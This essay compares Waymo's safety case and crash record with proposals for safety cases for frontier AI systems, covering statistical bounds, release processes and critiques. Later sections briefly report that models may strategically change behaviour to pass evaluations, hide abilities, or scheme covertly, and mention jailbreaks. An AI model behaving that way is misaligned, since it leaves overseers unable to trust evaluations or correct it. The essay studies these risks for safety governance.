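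New methods are usually used for information only at first, and become formal criteria after several parts of the company review them. Waymo also uses a "hillclimbing report", a set of frequently measured indicators that show whether a software change has improved performance.

The Safety Board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude a new capability, such as driving in denser fog, from the approved conditions. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles unevenly between cities, and introduce the release gradually. If the software's performance in rain is uncertain, for instance, the board might allow fewer miles in a rainy city than in a dry one.

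Excluding fog from a release removes a hazardous condition, while a mileage cap only reduces the amount of driving. Suppose Waymo expects one serious injury per ten million miles. Capping the release at one million miles limits the expected number of serious injuries to 0.1, but a pedestrian who meets one of the cars is in just as much danger as before. The cap is most valuable when Waymo is unsure of its estimate, because it reduces the harm from a mistake while the company collects data.

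Favaro and colleagues say that single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones, so the process can stop a release. They don't give the safety case a comparable role. The people who write it belong to a separate assurance group, which is outside the three levels of approval and which documents the process and checks its assumptions. In the published account, nobody has to sign off on the safety case before a particular release goes out. If the group found a serious flaw, the decision-makers would presumably hear about it, but Favaro and colleagues don't say whether it would delay a launch.

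### What the road data add

Crash records can be used to check how safe Waymo's cars are without reading the safety case. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published one such check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that the driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile.

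To make the records comparable, the researchers read crash reports from Waymo and other companies and kept only the crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent for Waymo. It had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

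Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than cars with human drivers. This is evidence against the worry that Waymo's cars avoid hitting things by braking so abruptly that other vehicles hit them.

IIHS did its own analysis for the study but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Companies don't have to report that figure, and IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because Waymo volunteers it. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Outside researchers therefore have no assured way to keep checking Waymo's forecasts.

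Waymo's own figures cover much more driving and are more favorable. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million rider-only miles, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 95 percent reduction works out to about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes, compared with the institute's 35 percent for crashes in general. Those two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

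Waymo publishes the crash lists and mileage behind these comparisons, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. In that study, its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so old cars can't explain most of the difference.

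### Deaths

The hardest objection, raised by Koopman in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, concerns deaths. He called Waymo's statements that it was already saving lives "hype", and calculated that it would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than an average human driver. At Waymo's pace then of about 50,000 paid rides a week, that would take roughly 20 years.

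The arithmetic is the same as for a validation target. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate *r* is the value that gives such a record a 5 percent chance:

e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 million miles with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is one per 100 million miles, which is Koopman's approximate figure for human drivers. The national death rate is slightly higher.

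Koopman's timetable is out of date. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so its cars drove about 50 million more by the end of June. At that pace, 300 million miles take about a year and a half. But Waymo no longer has a record of zero:

- In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Shaban, a reporter at NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
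- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck and killed the rider and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported.

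*Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash*, a review by the law firm Reyes Law, also counts three fatal crashes through August 2026 and finds that the records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. The Dallas crash happened after Waymo's June cutoff, in a city its published mileage doesn't cover. Excluding it leaves two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million miles.

Waymo's other crash comparisons count every crash its vehicles are involved in, regardless of fault. On that basis, two fatal crashes give an upper bound of about 6.3/n, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. This is well above the human figure, so the data can't rule out that Waymo is worse. But they don't suggest that it is, because a fleet with exactly one fatal crash per 100 million miles would have two or fewer over this distance about half the time.

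If only fatal crashes that a Waymo caused were counted, there would apparently be none, and the upper bound on the rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. The fair comparison would then be with the rate at which human drivers cause fatal crashes, which is lower than the rate for all fatal crashes.

The human figure is also only roughly comparable to Waymo's. It includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It is also a count of crashes, while Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. Because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles, counting vehicles instead would raise the human rate and make Waymo compare more favorably. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

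With two fatal crashes on record, Waymo would need about 630 million miles to bring the upper bound on its fatal-crash rate down to one per 100 million miles, and each further fatal crash would add roughly 140 million miles. In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the broader question was still open. The evidence now strongly favors Waymo on crashes and injuries in the cities studied, but it doesn't yet show whether robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers.

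The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many crashes cause both. It isn't proof, because an automated fleet could have a rare, lethal fault that seldom causes lesser injuries. Koopman points out that the mileage calculation assumes software updates never introduce new defects. Waymo pools miles from many releases because dividing them would leave too little data for each. The combined record is therefore good evidence about the process that approved those releases, but only indirect evidence about the newest release.

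## How the paper is used in debates over frontier AI

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers write a safety case before deploying a frontier system. They were mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They cited Waymo's paper three times.

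### What the citations support

Two of the three citations simply support the statement that safety cases are already in use for self-driving cars. In the third, Buhl and colleagues list three purposes a safety case can serve inside a company: informing major decisions such as whether to deploy, managing risk over the life of a system, and building trust with users and governments. They write that many companies in other industries use safety cases "for all three purposes", and cite Waymo's paper for autonomous vehicles.

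The evidence for the three purposes is uneven. In March 2023 Waymo was still developing its safety case, and Favarò and colleagues say the company's safety framework had guided the launches in Arizona and California. The paper is therefore good evidence that a leading company thought a safety case worth writing, but weaker evidence that it had used one to make a decision.

The paper mostly describes what Waymo intends to do about risk management. For example, the limitations column in Waymo's argument tables is meant to help staff decide what to improve next. The paper gives the most support for claims about trust, since the first reason Favarò and colleagues give for publishing is to help safety professionals and the public understand Waymo's practices. But Waymo published only its method, and a paper about one company can't show what many companies do.

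The general claim is still sound. Aurora published a safety case framework in 2021, and by 2025, after Buhl and colleagues wrote, Waymo was describing its own safety case as a working tool for documenting and testing its methods.

They cite Waymo as a precedent but don't use its hazard categories, its five dimensions or its Case Credibility Assessment. They take the details of how safety cases for cars work from a 2022 book by Philip Koopman, including the common goal of being at least as safe as a human driver and the advice to track risk indicators after launch.

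### Other work on frontier AI

Seven months earlier, in *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had set out four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisors vouch for it. They don't cite Waymo. They based their structure on failure modes and effects analysis, an older engineering method that examines how each part of a system could fail.

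Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, don't cite Waymo either, and use a different paper as their example for autonomous cars. But they say their structure was influenced by templates that Robin Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2021, mainly for autonomous vehicles.

Their template somewhat resembles Waymo's argument table. Both link claims to evidence through explicit arguments and leave room for reasons to doubt an argument. Favarò and colleagues adapted the table partly from a 1998 manual that Bloomfield co-wrote, which is enough to explain the similarity.

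The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities both use the proposals by Clymer's and Buhl's groups to define safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind also refer to these proposals in their frontier safety frameworks, the company-wide policies by which AI developers assess and reduce severe risks. Any influence Waymo's paper had on these documents through these proposals would be slight, since Buhl and colleagues took from it only the fact that car companies write safety cases.

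### The two designs

Buhl and colleagues distinguish a frontier safety framework, which applies to all of a developer's most capable models, from a safety case, which applies to one system. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the people deciding on deployment receive it. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers commit to not deploying future generations of models until a case has passed internal review.

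The safety case has to show that the developer followed its frontier safety framework and that following it is enough for safety. Suppose the framework allows a release if the model fails a set of laboratory-planning tasks. A developer could run the tests correctly and still release a dangerous model if it had chosen the wrong tasks, so the safety case must also justify the choice of tasks.

This is close to Waymo's practice. Waymo also uses its safety case to examine whether its approval methods make sense, and its claim template requires a justification for every acceptance criterion.

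The designs differ most in how the safety case affects a decision. Under Waymo's published process, a release doesn't have to wait for the safety case, so the same argument can serve many software releases. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the case covers a model plus a stated amount of later improvement, including a year of progress in prompting and supporting software. Once the model improves beyond that amount, the developer has to write a new case.

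Making approval depend on the safety case gives the case more influence, but it also gives the people writing it a stronger reason to reach the conclusion their employer wants. That would worsen the confirmation bias that Nancy Leveson sees in safety cases. Waymo's arrangement puts less pressure on the writers, but it also gives their findings less influence.

Buhl and colleagues consider a capable review body one of the most important factors in using safety cases well, and they want third parties to take part in the review. They also suggest that an outside group write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Waymo instead has its own staff do all the review of the safety case and uses a column for counter-arguments.

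Buhl and colleagues also require a safety case to argue that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer followed a good process. By contrast, four of Waymo's twelve release criteria are mainly about process.

### Where the comparison works

The conditions that made a safety case attractive to Waymo also exist in frontier AI. Both industries build systems that depend on machine learning, and neither has settled rules for showing that such a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases suit an industry where experts can't yet say which precise precautions work, developers know much more than regulators, and there are few developers to supervise. The driverless taxi industry also broadly met these conditions in 2023.

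Frontier AI developers and self-driving car companies both release new versions often and learn from them in use. If a safety case estimates how often a model will refuse harmful requests, Buhl and colleagues want the developer to measure the actual rate after launch. Waymo similarly compares predicted and observed driving.

Both also have to build an argument from tests that are individually inadequate. The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues shows how this works for a language model:

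1. The developer identifies the easiest ways the model could increase cyber risk. One is helping a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
2. It chooses proxy tasks that require the same skills, such as "capture the flag" hacking exercises.
3. It tests the model on those tasks, with the tools and training that a real attacker might add.
4. It argues that a model that does poorly on the tasks can't give an attacker much help.

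Every step can fail. The developer may overlook a method of attack, the exercises may not resemble real hacking, or the testers may not draw out the model's full ability. Waymo has similar problems with its scenario library and simulator.

Goemans and colleagues leave open how a developer could combine sources of evidence that are each inadequate into adequate evidence. Waymo's published answer is to use overlapping methods and have experienced people weigh the results. This is reasonable for a taxi company, but it gives an AI developer no rule for deciding when the combined evidence is enough.

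### Where it breaks down

Waymo's argument covers a particular service within an operational design domain, the set of roads, places and weather in which its cars may drive. It excludes even deliveries made with the same driving system. Favarò and colleagues explain that their approach "needs to be grounded in a specific definition of the operational use-case". A language model on general release may both write software and answer questions about chemistry, and by Waymo's standard these uses would need separate arguments.

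Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications. That would bring frontier AI closer to Waymo's situation, but the models would lose some of the general usefulness that makes them valuable. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep the scope wide.

Users can also change a frontier system in ways that a taxi passenger can't. They can connect a model to other software, train it further if they have access, or search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. Waymo has to consider hackers too, but most people on the road around its cars aren't trying to make them fail.

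Waymo can take its fleet off the road if something goes wrong, but a developer that has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety case for such a model needs more foresight. A company that builds a product on someone else's model loses control in a different way. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the company can't keep the version it assessed.

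The human-driver benchmark is especially hard to replace for frontier AI. Human drivers cause a measurable amount of harm and society still lets them drive, which gives Waymo a rough indication of how much harm people will accept. AI developers have no comparable baseline for the risk that a model helps someone carry out mass murder, because there is no accepted rate at which human advisers do so.

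Goemans and colleagues use a cybersecurity apprentice as their human baseline. The model passes if it does no better than the apprentice, because the hazard in this kind of argument is the model's skill at dangerous tasks. Greater skill therefore makes a language model harder to defend as safe, whereas it generally makes a Waymo car easier to defend. Once the model can do the dangerous tasks, the developer needs a different argument.

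Buhl and colleagues warn that frontier models may strategically change their behavior to pass evaluations. Waymo is concerned about whether its simulator is realistic, but its published method does not check whether a car drives carefully only when it detects a test.

If a model might be hiding an ability, Goemans and colleagues suggest training it on successful examples of the task. If it still can't do the task, it probably lacks the ability, though the examples may have been poor, or a hostile government may have better ones.

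A remedy is harder to find when the model clearly has the ability and the developer argues that the model won't misuse it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reported cutting the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The drop is encouraging, but a model that had become better at recognizing the tests could produce the same result.

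### A threshold that experience can't reach

As an example of a numerical safety requirement, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year. The example is only part of a sketch, but it is useful for seeing what the kind of evidence used for road vehicles could establish.

If a developer ran its system for *T* years without such an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate would be about 3/*T*, by the same arithmetic that applies to fatal crashes. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million years without an event.

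Running more copies wouldn't shorten the wait, because this limit applies to the whole deployment. Waymo can collect evidence faster with a larger fleet because it measures risk per mile. If *N* independent copies each cause such events at a rate *r*, the total rate is *Nr*. After *T* years without an event, the upper bound on *r* is 3/(*NT*), so the bound on *Nr* is 3/*T*, which doesn't depend on the number of copies.

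One year without a catastrophe is very little evidence that a system is safe. Even a system with a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have a 5 percent chance of getting through its first year without one.

Clymer and colleagues use a looser threshold of 0.1 percent over a deployment period as their example, for catastrophes of roughly similar size. If the period is a year, their limit is 10,000 times more permissive, but confirming it by waiting would still take about 3,000 years. The large difference between these two early proposals' examples also suggests little agreement on what risk is acceptable.

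Goemans and colleagues require only that there be no "unacceptable" cyber risk, and set no numerical threshold. They argue that tying test results to a number would imply a precision that nobody has. This is honest, but whoever applies the standard must largely decide what "unacceptable" means. Outsiders are in a similar position with Waymo, which doesn't publish most of its targets.

Frontier developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Waymo does too before a launch, but it can later check its predictions against crashes. Its record already provides useful evidence about injuries, though not yet about deaths. An AI developer can check some of the smaller claims in its case, such as how often a filter catches a dangerous request. But it can't check whether a model's poor scores on hacking exercises mean a low risk of catastrophe unless catastrophes occur.

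### The 2026 critique

Writers on frontier AI can still appeal to the long history of safety cases in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, even if driverless cars are an imperfect model. Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York argue that these writers haven't justified that appeal. Habli also co-wrote the 2016 review of safety cases that Clymer's and Buhl's groups both cite as evidence that the method is already in established use.

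Feakins and colleagues mainly object that much of the frontier AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas in established practice engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. They contrast this literature with aerospace, where engineers base their confidence mainly on careful design decisions, and a test such as firing birds at an engine is one step among many. An AI developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has only the last part of such an argument.

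They think this undermines the reason for adopting safety cases, because success in older industries doesn't justify using the same methods for AI if those methods don't carry over. Their alternative starts with hazards and traces the measures against each one through development, deployment and later monitoring. For chemical and biological weapons, for instance, a developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record the risk that remains.

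The criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who say explicitly that they focus on deployment decisions, than to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the case when planning a training run and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this recommendation but consider it too brief. The proposal relies partly on precedent from other industries, but Buhl and colleagues also argue that writing out an argument exposes gaps in it, which would be true without that precedent.

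Feakins and colleagues also reject risk cases. They note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the method, and that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace safety cases. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a risk case would be useless alongside a safety case.

Feakins and colleagues also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, who argued on Redwood Research's blog in 2025 that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, partly because safety cases have bad "epistemic effects". They answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That would improve the evidence, but people who set out to argue that a system is safe can be biased at every stage.

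Lee and colleagues give a reason why some departure from older practice may be unavoidable. Traditional engineers specify what a system should do and then check that it does, while AI developers train a model and then discover what it can do. A record of careful training decisions is useful, but it can't support as much confidence as an aircraft design record until developers better understand how those decisions affect the model's behavior. Lee and colleagues want developers to revise safety cases continually as they discover new abilities, which is compatible with much of what the York group wants.

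Waymo only partly meets the York standard. Its safety case covers development and monitoring as well as release, but the company was still writing it more than two years after opening its driverless service to the public. Favarò and colleagues defend the timing by arguing that the company's methods had matured by then. An AI developer that followed the same schedule would release its model before finishing the safety case, which is what Buhl and colleagues want to prevent.
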